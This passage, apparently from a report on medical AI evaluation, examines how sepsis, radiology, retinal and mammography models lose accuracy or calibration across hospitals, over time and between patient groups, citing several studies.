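The same score can mean different things at different hospitals. A score of 14 in Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss far more patients or set off far more alarms than it expected.

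The exclusions show how hospital routine can affect a model. In the first hour of a visit, the revised model gives no reliable score until the laboratory returns a blood count, and some hospitals get one faster than others. In Michigan, 30% of the sepsis cases began before the model had a usable score. If it gave no useful warning for those patients, a sensitivity of 60% means it caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there and about 54% at Emory.

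False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. At Mass General Brigham, the positive predictive value never rose above 50%, even at thresholds that few patients reached.

The revised model seems to depend less on physicians' suspicions. Wong and colleagues still found AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected). Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first antibiotic or culture order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those from before the first lactate order.

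Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests, so this time its figures held up. That is progress, but it isn't evidence that a finished model will work at a new hospital, because each hospital had supplied training data. Wong and colleagues say they cannot judge how the model would do without that data. The procedure for building a model did transfer successfully, but it gives each hospital its own version, with its own error rate, which the hospital needs to test. This weakens Relins and Birks's argument that a finding about a narrow tool in one deployment applies to the next.

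As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### How much accuracy do Epic's other tools lose?

Sepsis could be an unusually hard case, so it helps to look at other tasks too. Patel and colleagues gathered 22 outside tests of Epic's predictive tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and compared the results with the company's own figures.

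| What the tool predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (original model) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Two of the six tools lost almost nothing, one lost a little, and the other three lost more than 0.1, which is a large drop. A buyer could not have predicted from Epic's figures which tools would hold up, because the end-of-life tool did not, despite having one of the best figures.

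The deterioration tool matched its advertised figure on average, but its results at individual sites ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. The 0.63 came from a study of 500 COVID-19 patients, so it may be due more to an unusual disease than to an unusual hospital. The sepsis average has a narrower base than its eleven results suggest, because nine of them come from the 2023 study and the other two from Michigan.

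Epic replied that the review mostly covered first-generation models and that its current sepsis model has local training built in, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The reply is accurate, but it is less reassuring for organisations that still use the first-generation models.

### The Epic model did not have FDA clearance

Neither version of Epic's sepsis model had FDA clearance during these studies. The agency authorised its first sepsis AI, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024, as MedTech Dive reported. Two years later, Bayesian Health received the first clearance for an AI system that, like Epic's, monitors patients continuously for sepsis. Hospitals had been using many such tools as clinical decision support without FDA review, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives*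 (2026).

The Epic case is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a narrow purpose is enough to make AI safe. The model had one task and one kind of output, and its maker had published a performance figure, yet hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders found out how it performed. The case is much weaker evidence about regulated devices, because no regulator had examined the model.

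A review might have caught the problem if reviewers had objected to defining sepsis by billing codes. But a test at a few sites would not necessarily have exposed the weakness, because Epic's own figures came from three sites. The FDA authorised the ImmunoScore based on a study of 750 people, also at three sites.

The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) lists Bayesian Health's sepsis software as cleared on 30 April 2026. In the company's test on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, the software flagged 79.4% of sepsis cases and left 89.5% of the other encounters unflagged, according to the summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026). Physicians reviewed cases to decide which patients had sepsis. The software's sensitivity was much higher than the 33% that the Michigan team measured for Epic's original model, although the patients and definitions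 differ. False alarms were still common, as only 11.7% of the flags were correct.

The predicate for this device was the ImmunoScore, which is meant for patients whom a physician already suspects of having sepsis. Bayesian Health's software monitors adult patients throughout the hospital, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. Because these groups of patients are quite different, the predicate's results are of little use in predicting how well the newer product will work. Nearly all the evidence has to come from the company's own test, and an independent test at other hospitals would add a lot to it.

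### Sepsis Watch, a model that moved more easily

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina has used its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, since November 2018. Its developers trained it on Duke patients from 2014 and 2015. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four Ohio emergency departments run by Summa Health, a community health system. The AUCs ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

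It is hard to say whether the model became more or less accurate when it moved from Duke to Ohio, because an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives three different AUCs for Duke: 0.83, 0.882 and 0.943. Summa Health had not retrained the model, yet the Ohio results show no drop in accuracy close to the one Epic's original model suffered.

Several things probably helped. The researchers used their own earlier definition of sepsis, based on temperature, heart rate, laboratory values and an order for a blood culture, which avoided differences in billing. They tested the model only in emergency departments and only on the first 36 hours of each visit, where sepsis seems easiest to predict. They also excluded patients who already met the criteria within an hour of arrival. Valan and colleagues stress the diversity of the Duke patients, 30% of whom were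 Black. That may have contributed, but the study did not compare the model with one trained on a less diverse group.

Despite its high AUCs, the model raised many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was between 16% and 24%, much like that of Epic's revised model. The sites also differed more than the AUCs suggest. When the researchers set the threshold so that one alert in five was correct, the model caught 76% of cases in Akron City Hospital's emergency department but only 27% at a standalone emergency department in Green, which had the highest AUC of the four sites.

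The test also used past records, and it was not fully independent because several of the researchers work at the Duke institute that developed the model. The result is encouraging because it shows that a model can rank patients well in another state five years later, but it does not show that the model would help staff there.

### Shortcuts

Some models fail at other hospitals because they never properly learned to recognize the disease. During training, a model can use anything in the data that helps it match the known answers, including marks that have nothing to do with the patient's body. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

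*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) was an early demonstration that a model can perform worse at a hospital it was not trained on. The model was trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the National Institutes of Health images. The model's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

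The researchers also found that a model could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. Hospitals differ in the metal markers technicians place on the image, how their machines process it, and whether they use portable scanners for their sickest patients. Knowing the hospital was enough for a good score, since ranking every Mount Sinai patient above all others, without looking at any lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

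As a simplified example, suppose hospital A has 300 pneumonia patients among 1,000, and hospital B has 10 among 1,000. A program gives everyone at A a high score and everyone at B a low one. About 97% of the ill patients are at A, but only 41% of the healthy ones are. A random ill patient therefore scores higher than a random healthy one 57% of the time, and they tie 42% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUC across both hospitals is 0.78. At either hospital alone it is 0.5, because everyone there has the same score.

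A holdout set can't expose this kind of error because its images contain the same marks. Narrowness doesn't prevent it either. The developers gave the model one clearly stated task, and it learned a second way to score well on that task.

Hospital records offer similar shortcuts. A model can learn from a laboratory test's result and also from the fact that somebody ordered the test. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues trained a research model on American intensive-care records, and its inputs included which measurements were missing for each patient. They warn that a model can learn a particular hospital's habits from this information. Without retraining, the research model's AUC fell from 0.84 on American patients to 0.67 on 40,132 intensive-care admissions in Berlin. Hospital habits are only one possible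 reason for the drop, because the Berlin data lacked laboratory cultures and the team had to define infection differently there.

### Do radiology products hold up better?

Scans are more uniform than hospital records, and most cleared AI devices work on images. The evidence on radiology models is better, but still far from reassuring. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on outside data. Performance fell for 70 of them (81%). On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for about half of the 86 and by at least 0.10 for about a quarter.

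That review covers radiology algorithms in general, many of which never became products. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Failure Mode Analysis of a Deep Learning Algorithm for the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Voter and colleagues, 2021) tested a cleared product, made by Aidoc, that finds bleeding on head scans. On 3,605 scans at the University of Wisconsin, the product's sensitivity was 92.3% and its specificity 97.7%, compared with 93.6% and 92.3% in Aidoc's application to the FDA. The difference in sensitivity is well within the range of chance, so the product appears to have lost no accuracy, at least at this one hospital.

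Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) compared several products on images from seven Dutch hospitals in *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection and Bone Age Prediction*. Two programs that estimate a child's bone age were about as accurate as human readers. Of seven programs that look for lung nodules on chest X-rays, four had higher AUCs than the readers (0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.81). The other three were not significantly better.

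These results are good news for narrow AI, but only nine of the 17 eligible products took part in the Dutch comparison. Companies that expect a poor result have little reason to volunteer, so the products that nobody has tested independently may well be worse than the ones in the study.

### Google's eye screening in Thailand

A model that reads images correctly can also fail because a clinic can't produce images it will accept. Google developed a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. On past photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, its sensitivity was about 97%, compared with about 74% for the human graders. But that test included only photographs good enough to grade.

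*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede et al., 2020) describes what happened when nurses began using the system in Thai clinics. In the first six months the nurses submitted 1,838 images, and the system rejected 393 of them (21%) as too poor to assess. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly for photography. Slow internet connections also caused delays. When the system rejected an image, the patient was supposed to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in the photograph.

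Rejecting a blurred image is safer than giving an unreliable result, so the system was arguably working as designed. But the 97% sensitivity did not apply to patients whose photographs it rejected. A clinic would also have needed to know the share of patients for whom the system gives any result, which tests on previously selected images could not measure.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports a better outcome in a later trial at nine Thai primary-care sites. The trial screened more than 7,600 patients, and specialists checked the model's results. The model's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and its specificity was 95.4%, almost the same as theirs.

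## Does a model keep working as the hospital changes?

Testing a model on a hospital's own records shows how well it would have done on past patients. The model then stays the same unless its maker updates it, while the hospital replaces scanners, rewrites protocols and sees new diseases. These changes can make the model perform worse. This is called drift, and it is dataset shift within one place over time.

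### What changes around a fixed model

Some changes stop a model from running at all. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses 17 imaging algorithms that its own staff developed. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the weekly runs of one of them, which maps nerve fibres, fell to zero after the label on a type of MRI scan changed and the routing software stopped sending it those scans. A change to the computer systems cut off another algorithm, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. Staff soon noticed both problems because a count of zero is easy to spot.

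A problem is harder to notice when the model keeps producing results. In *dashi*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) call this a silent failure. A new scanner or a change in record-keeping can cause one. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* reports that hospitals began to use new diagnosis codes during the pandemic, and that models trained on the older codes became less accurate from 2020 onwards.

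A change in how physicians order tests can also make a model less accurate, because some models, such as Epic's original sepsis predictor, use those orders to estimate risk. Suppose physicians order a lactate test for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 have sepsis. The order alone then indicates a 40% risk. If a new protocol extends the test to 500 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis, the same order indicates a risk of only 10%. A model that still gives the order its old weight will raise many more false alarms, even if the patients have not changed.

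A new disease can quickly change a hospital's mix of patients and how often a model flags them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from Epic's original model around the time of each health system's first COVID-19 case. The model flagged 9% of patients a day three weeks before that case and 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which explains part of the rise. But the number of alerts also grew by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

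The researchers did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and many alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger. But hospitals had designed their sepsis response mainly for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment.

### Correct ranking, wrong risks

A model's predicted risks can become badly wrong while its AUC hardly changes. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into three groups by their risk of becoming seriously ill, and its predictions are exactly right when the hospital starts using it. The table shows two ways things might later change. In the first, better care halves the number of illnesses in every group. In the second, staff give early treatment to the high-risk group because the model flagged it, and illnesses halve in that group alone.

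| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Ill at launch | Ill after better care for all | Ill after early treatment of flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 60% | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Medium risk | 100 | 20% | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Low risk | 800 | 2.5% | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| AUC | | | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

When care improves for everyone, the AUC falls from 0.86 to 0.84, which few hospitals would notice, but the model now predicts twice as many illnesses as occur. If the hospital moves every patient with a predicted risk above 50% to intensive care, it still moves 100 people, but only 30 of them would have become seriously ill. If illness had become more common instead, the model would have understated the risks, and some patients who needed intensive care would have stayed below the threshold.

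The same thing has happened with real models. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, cites a nine-year study of models that predict acute kidney injury. The models' ability to rank patients by risk stayed stable while their calibration drifted.

### When a model changes the outcomes it predicts

In the last column of the table, the alert has prevented 30 illnesses, but the AUC has fallen to 0.78 because 30 patients whom the model rightly ranked as high-risk now count as healthy. An auditor would find that only 30 of the 100 high-risk patients became ill. The figure is the same when care improves for everyone, so the auditor cannot tell from it whether the model exaggerates the risk or the staff acted on its warning in time.

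Retraining the model on these records could do harm. The retrained model would estimate such patients' risk at 30%, and if the alert threshold is 50%, it would stop flagging them. Staff would no longer treat them early, and the number becoming ill would rise back to about 60 in every 100. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns of this effect and says that researchers still need methods to distinguish it from ordinary dataset shift.

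This makes it harder for people to learn from a narrow system's failures and repair it. The hospital needs to know what would have happened without the alert, which its records don't show.

### Four systems that nobody changed

Most studies of deployed models compare a few points in time, so they cannot show when a decline began. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. All four had met the organisation's standards in testing before launch, and nobody retrained them or changed their inputs, thresholds or purpose afterwards.

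Kopanitsa measured calibration by fitting a line between predicted and real risks:

log-odds of the real risk = intercept + slope × log-odds of the predicted risk,

where the log-odds of a risk *p* is the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Perfect calibration gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with the highest risks too high and the lowest too low.

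In the table, each set of three figures covers the test before launch, the first six months of use and the period after that.

| System | What it predicts | AUC | Calibration slope | Usual wait for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| B | Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
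| C | A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D | A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

In the first six months, the AUCs of systems A and B each fell by only 0.01, but their calibration slopes fell by 0.13. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have thought both systems were still working well. By the later period, system A's slope was 0.71 and its intercept was −0.36. If both figures describe the same fitted line, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% had a real risk of about 65%, and one with a predicted risk of 5% had a real risk of about 8%.

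Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails earlier and more consistently than ranking. That describes systems A and B well, but system D less well. System D, which works on features taken from scans, lost 0.03 of AUC in the first six months and 0.07 overall, the largest loss of the four, although its slope fell the least. System C lost so little AUC that chance could explain it. The four systems got worse in different ways, so no single measure would have detected every decline early.

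Some of the early loss may come from the switch from stored records to live ones, in which some results have not yet arrived, rather than from drift. The loss appeared quickly, with the average slope already 0.08 lower in the first three months, compared with 0.11 lower over the first six. The further decline after six months is better evidence that the systems got worse with time.

### Why missing data gave an earlier warning

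For system C, the outcomes needed to measure calibration usually took two to eight weeks to arrive, and the hospital then needed enough ill patients to calculate a reliable slope. Missing inputs, however, are visible as soon as the model runs. If the share of patients without a recent blood pressure reading doubles in March, a technician can see the increase that month.

Missing inputs can also make a model perform worse. In systems A and B, the gaps grew most in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and forms that staff had not yet completed. When a result arrives after the model has made its prediction, the model has less information about an equally ill patient than it had in testing.

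Kopanitsa found that calibration got worse as more inputs were missing or late. For system A, an increase of one standard deviation in missing inputs was associated with a calibration slope 0.42 standard deviations lower. The corresponding figure for changes in patients' demographics was 0.05, which could be due to chance. In models that pooled the systems, signals about data and workflow explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, whereas changes in the patient population explained 5% to 7%. The ranges reflect which system Kopanitsa left out. The changes in data also tended to occur before or at the same time as the loss of calibration.

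The warning from missing data is useful, but the evidence has gaps. Kopanitsa does not report how many weeks of warning it gave. Missing inputs and poor calibration both increased over the same months, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. The pooled model adjusted for time, which reduces this problem without removing it. All four systems got worse, so the study also cannot show how often missing data would raise a false alarm about a system that was working well.

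The study has one author and covers one organisation. Because the systems are anonymous, outsiders can't compare the results with those from other hospitals that use the same products, or tell whether a regulator had authorised any of them. Kopanitsa also did not model how the systems affected care, so part of the apparent decline in systems A and B might be a result of staff acting on them. This matters particularly for system A, because an alert might prompt a transfer to intensive care or make one unnecessary. The study shows convincingly that unchanged systems can drift within two years, but its figures are a poor guide to how fast other products will drift.

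### A software upgrade in Scotland

Gradual drift rarely has one identifiable cause, but researchers in Scotland traced a sudden change to a single event. They ran Mia, a CE-marked breast-screening program made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, on mammograms from 55,916 women whom the National Health Service (NHS) in Grampian screened between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1 and flags her for call-back if the score reaches a threshold.

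The first problem was the threshold. Kheiron had preset it at 0.1117, which flagged 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had called back 5.0%. Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well, but the threshold was wrong for these images. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from Hologic machines, but had not evaluated it on this Hologic model.

Kheiron then used some of the local data to set a new threshold of 0.2938. With this threshold, the monthly flag rate jumped partway through the period.

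| Share of women flagged each month | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The service had upgraded the software on four of its five mammography machines, each on a different date, and the flag rate rose at each of the four when it was upgraded. A change in the women who came for screening is unlikely to have coincided with all those dates, and the version of Mia stayed the same throughout. The upgrade included several enhancements that may have changed how the images looked. The human readers coped with them, and the first reader's sensitivity and specificity were both slightly higher afterwards.

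Kheiron solved the problem with two thresholds, 0.2712 for images from the old software and 0.4319 for images from the new. Among 45,444 women whose data had not been used to set the thresholds, Mia flagged 13.0%, compared with 48.3% at the preset threshold. That was about 16,000 fewer women, but Mia also flagged fewer of the 303 cancers that screening had found, 277 compared with 298. The first reader had found 261 of the 303 while flagging 5.4% of the women.

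No patient was affected, because the researchers used old images. In a working clinic, staff would have noticed a threefold increase in flags within weeks. If the upgrade had lowered the scores instead, the clinic might have welcomed the drop in flags while Mia missed more cancers.

The repair also required data that a clinic may not have. The images taken after the upgrade included so few cancers that the researchers had to give Kheiron 35 more. Screening across the whole Grampian service found about 12 cancers a month, so a single clinic could take much longer to collect 35 than a technician takes to install an upgrade.

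### Stable ranking in London

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern at other hospitals. The researchers first tested Google's breast-screening AI on mammograms that five NHS services took in 2015 and 2016. They then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 London screening sites in 2023, without its results affecting anyone's care.

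The AI's AUC was 0.98 on both the older and the newer images when the researchers used the same definition of cancer. This is some of the best evidence that an imaging model can stay accurate for years. But the London figure is based on only 73 cancers and excludes any that appeared after the screening visit. Most of the other results came from the older images, where the researchers could follow the women for 39 months.

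The threshold, which the researchers had set using the older data, worked less well. In roughly the first two weeks, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one London service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. At the second service, that was still about twice the first reader's rate, which was now 4.7%.

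Equipment may again be part of the explanation. In the older data, the AI flagged 10.9% of women imaged on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, the machine used in Grampian, but only 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic machine. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* notes that most studies have tested one algorithm at one site on one type of machine, so they often miss such differences.

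In both countries the AI ranked women well, and changing the threshold removed most of the excess flags. This failure was much milder than the one at Michigan, where Epic's model could not rank patients before treatment began. But a screening service acts on the flags, so with the wrong threshold its staff would have had to handle all the excess ones, however good the AUC was. The sensitivity and specificity on a product's label hold only for a particular threshold and kind of image.

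### Do 91% of models get worse?

Papers on medical AI sometimes give the impression that nearly all models decay. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), about a commercial detector of brain bleeds, says that over 90% of AI models can get worse over time. The figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), in which Vela, Sharp and colleagues found degradation in 91% of their cases.

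Vela and colleagues drew those cases from 128 pairs, made by combining four standard types of model with 32 datasets. Fifteen of the datasets concerned flight delays at American airports, eleven concerned share prices, and two concerned the weather in Basel. The other four came from outpatient facilities at a hospital, where the models predicted how long patients would wait for an examination. None of the models was a medical device, and none diagnosed diseases or read scans.

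The researchers also used a different measure from the one a hospital would care about. They trained each model on one year of data and compared its error at various later dates with its error at the start, so a pair could count as degraded without becoming useless. Some models, including one for patient waiting times, kept almost the same error for several years. The 91% therefore can't be used to estimate how many medical devices will fail, or even how many will get noticeably worse.

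Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, but many models still got worse. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, while a simple linear model stayed accurate on the same data. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a model is safe just because nothing obvious has changed, or that two products for the same task will degrade in the same way.

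Nobody has a comparable figure for medical devices in use. The closest measure of harm comes from individual models, and the decline can be modest. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a research model that predicted sepsis in intensive care. The researchers trained it on patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had originally. In a unit that admits 2,000 patients a year, that would mean about 20 more missed cases and 140 more false alarms.

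## Does a model work equally well for all patients?

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients every year still learns mainly how well the model does on average. A good average can hide a group of patients for whom the model fails. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 84%, and 47% of the ill patients are women. If every patient it missed was a woman, it would catch all the ill men but only 66% of the ill women. For a group that makes up a share *x* of the ill patients,

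lowest possible sensitivity in the group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ *x*.

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to Lunit Insight CXR, a program that reads chest X-rays. If a group makes up 14% of the patients, as Asian patients typically did in the datasets the paper reviewed, the lowest possible sensitivity for that group is zero, which means the program could miss every ill Asian patient and still have an overall sensitivity of 85%.

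These are arithmetical limits, and nothing suggests that Lunit's program comes near them, but only separate results for each group can rule them out. Few studies publish such results. Of the 545 studies of commercial radiology AI that Walston and colleagues found, only 77 gave both the size of a group, by age, sex or ethnicity, and the product's results for it. Only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report such results than older ones. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) found no approved product in Japan with performance reported by age, sex or ethnicity. In the United States, nearly all the FDA's public summaries leave out patients' demographics.

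### Why a model may fail one group

If a model's training data includes too few patients from some group, adding more of them may not be enough to make it work well for that group. Coleman (2026), in *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, points out that a training set can include many people from a group but only scans that look much alike, which leaves the model unprepared for an unusual member of the group. A small 2021 experiment, described in *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025), also suggests that the number of images is not all that matters. Models trained on lighter skin were better at telling two skin cancers apart than models trained on darker skin, even though each training set had 150 images. With sets that small, differences in photo quality might explain the result.

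Disease can also be harder to see in some bodies. Dense breast tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) tested a research model on small regions of mammograms and found that false positives were about 2.5 times as likely in the densest breasts as in the comparison group. Race and age no longer predicted false positives once the researchers adjusted for other features. A hospital that compared only racial groups could therefore see a gap and look for the wrong remedy.

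Biased labels are another cause, and they are harder to detect. Coleman cites a 2019 study of a program that used predicted health costs as a stand-in for patients' need for extra care. Less money is spent on Black patients because they have less access to care, so the program understated their needs. Diagnoses can be biased in the same way, and a test may not reveal it. Suppose 100 people in a group are ill, but doctors diagnosed only 70 of them and the records list the other 30 as healthy. A model that flags exactly the 70 diagnosed people would have a sensitivity of 100% in the test, although it found only 70% of the people who were ill.

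This problem complicates the best-known study of unequal performance in chest X-ray models. In 2021, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained research models on large public datasets and measured how often the models classified ill patients as healthy. The models made this error more often for groups that already receive worse care, such as Black and Hispanic patients and women, and especially for people in more than one of those groups. Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker replied that the test data probably had the same biases as the training data, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gap came from the models. The models may still have been unfair, but a fair test needs labels from a better source than the one that supplied the training labels.

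A gap can appear even when the labels are right and every predicted risk is correct. In this invented example, a model flags anyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%, and each group has 1,000 patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 20% risk, all flagged | 400 (80 ill) | 100 (20 ill) |
| Patients with a 5% risk, none flagged | 600 (30 ill) | 900 (45 ill) |
| Sensitivity | 73% | 31% |
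| Healthy patients flagged | 36% | 9% |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 20% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and a flag means the same thing in both groups. But it misses 27% of the ill patients in group A and 69% in group B, because more of group B's illness occurs in people whose individual risk is low. To catch more of the ill patients in group B, the hospital would have to flag people in that group whose risk is only 5%, while leaving people in group A with the same risk unflagged. Better engineering can't settle whether that would be fairer, because the answer depends on values.

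A model's performance also depends on which patients are used to set its threshold. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) examined three AI systems, all of which performed better in women over 70 than in women aged 40 to 49. When the researchers set the thresholds using only the younger women and applied them to the whole population, the systems found 19% to 36% more cancers, but false positives rose by 130% to 232%.

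### Six ill patients are not enough

Tests done before sale usually include too few patients to check how well a model works for every group. Suppose a test has 300 patients, the median size in the FDA summaries, and 20% of them are ill. A group that makes up a tenth of the sample has 30 patients, of whom about six are ill.

Suppose the model catches all six. If its true sensitivity in the group were 54%, the chance of that result would be 0.54⁶, or about 2.5%, which is the usual cut-off for the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a model that misses nearly half of the group's ill patients.

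Ruling out a sensitivity below 90% would require the model to correctly identify 36 out of 36 ill patients. With the same proportions, the test would need 1,800 people. In breast screening, where about 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, it would need 45,000. Makers can reduce these numbers by deliberately including more ill patients from small groups, but they have to find those patients first.

Walston and colleagues did a similar calculation for programs that detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points in each sex, a study needs 139 infected men and 139 infected women. If a tenth of the people tested are infected, the study must test about 2,800 people. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets may be too small to compare men with women, let alone smaller groups.

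Finding no significant difference in a small study is therefore poor evidence of equal performance. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (2025) found none by age, race or breast density, but had only 202 patients, and its authors asked for larger studies. Small samples can also make a gap look more solid than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (2026) tested three consumer skin apps and ChatGPT. Their accuracy was 25.0% on the lightest skin and 18.4% on the darkest, but the difference amounts to nine answers out of 136, which could easily be chance. (The low accuracy on every skin tone is a more serious problem for anyone who uses these apps.)

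False alarms are easier to study than misses, because most patients in a typical test are healthy. A gap in specificity between patient groups may therefore become clear long before a gap in sensitivity would.

### Mammograms after surgery or a biopsy

A recent test of an FDA-cleared product found this pattern in patients with surgical scars in the breast or clips, the small markers doctors often leave at a biopsy site. Few people would think of these patients as a minority. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) checked how well ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara worked for such patients at Johns Hopkins, where radiologists were already using it. Transpara rates each mammogram as low, intermediate or elevated risk.

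| | No surgery or clip | Earlier surgery | Clip only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 19,287 | 2,647 | 2,493 |
| Cancers | 164 | 21 | 20 |
| Women without cancer who got an elevated rating | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| Elevated ratings that were correct | 13.6% | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| Cancers with an intermediate or elevated rating | 92.1% | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| 95% confidence interval for the row above | 86.9% to 95.3% | 71.1% to 97.3% | 69.9% to 97.2% |

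The false positive rate at the elevated level more than doubled. ScreenPoint tells radiologists to expect cancer in about one in six elevated mammograms. The actual figure was about one in seven for women with neither surgery nor a clip, but about one in 18 after surgery and one in 20 with a clip. Cancer was about equally common in all three groups, so lower prevalence can't explain the difference.

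In some of the false alarms, Transpara had marked the clip or the scar itself, so a difference in appearance is the most likely cause. But women in the two affected groups were also older and more often had dense breasts, and Ambinder and colleagues did not separate the effects of these factors.

They conclude that sensitivity was "preserved" in both groups, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Transpara rated 19 of the 21 cancers after surgery as intermediate or elevated, but its true sensitivity in that group could be as low as 71%. It also marked the cancer itself slightly less often in the affected groups, in 80% to 81% of cases compared with 87%. This difference could also be due to chance, but a plausible explanation is that Transpara marks at most two findings on each view, so a scar and a clip could use up both marks.

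The study also reports that, within the two affected groups, women with false alarms were less likely to be White than women without them. That result needs checking because the comparison includes 202 false alarms after surgery, while the main results include 156.

About one in five women in this study had a clip or had previously had surgery. A label that listed Transpara's performance by age, sex and race would not have warned their radiologists.

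### Skin cancer on darker skin

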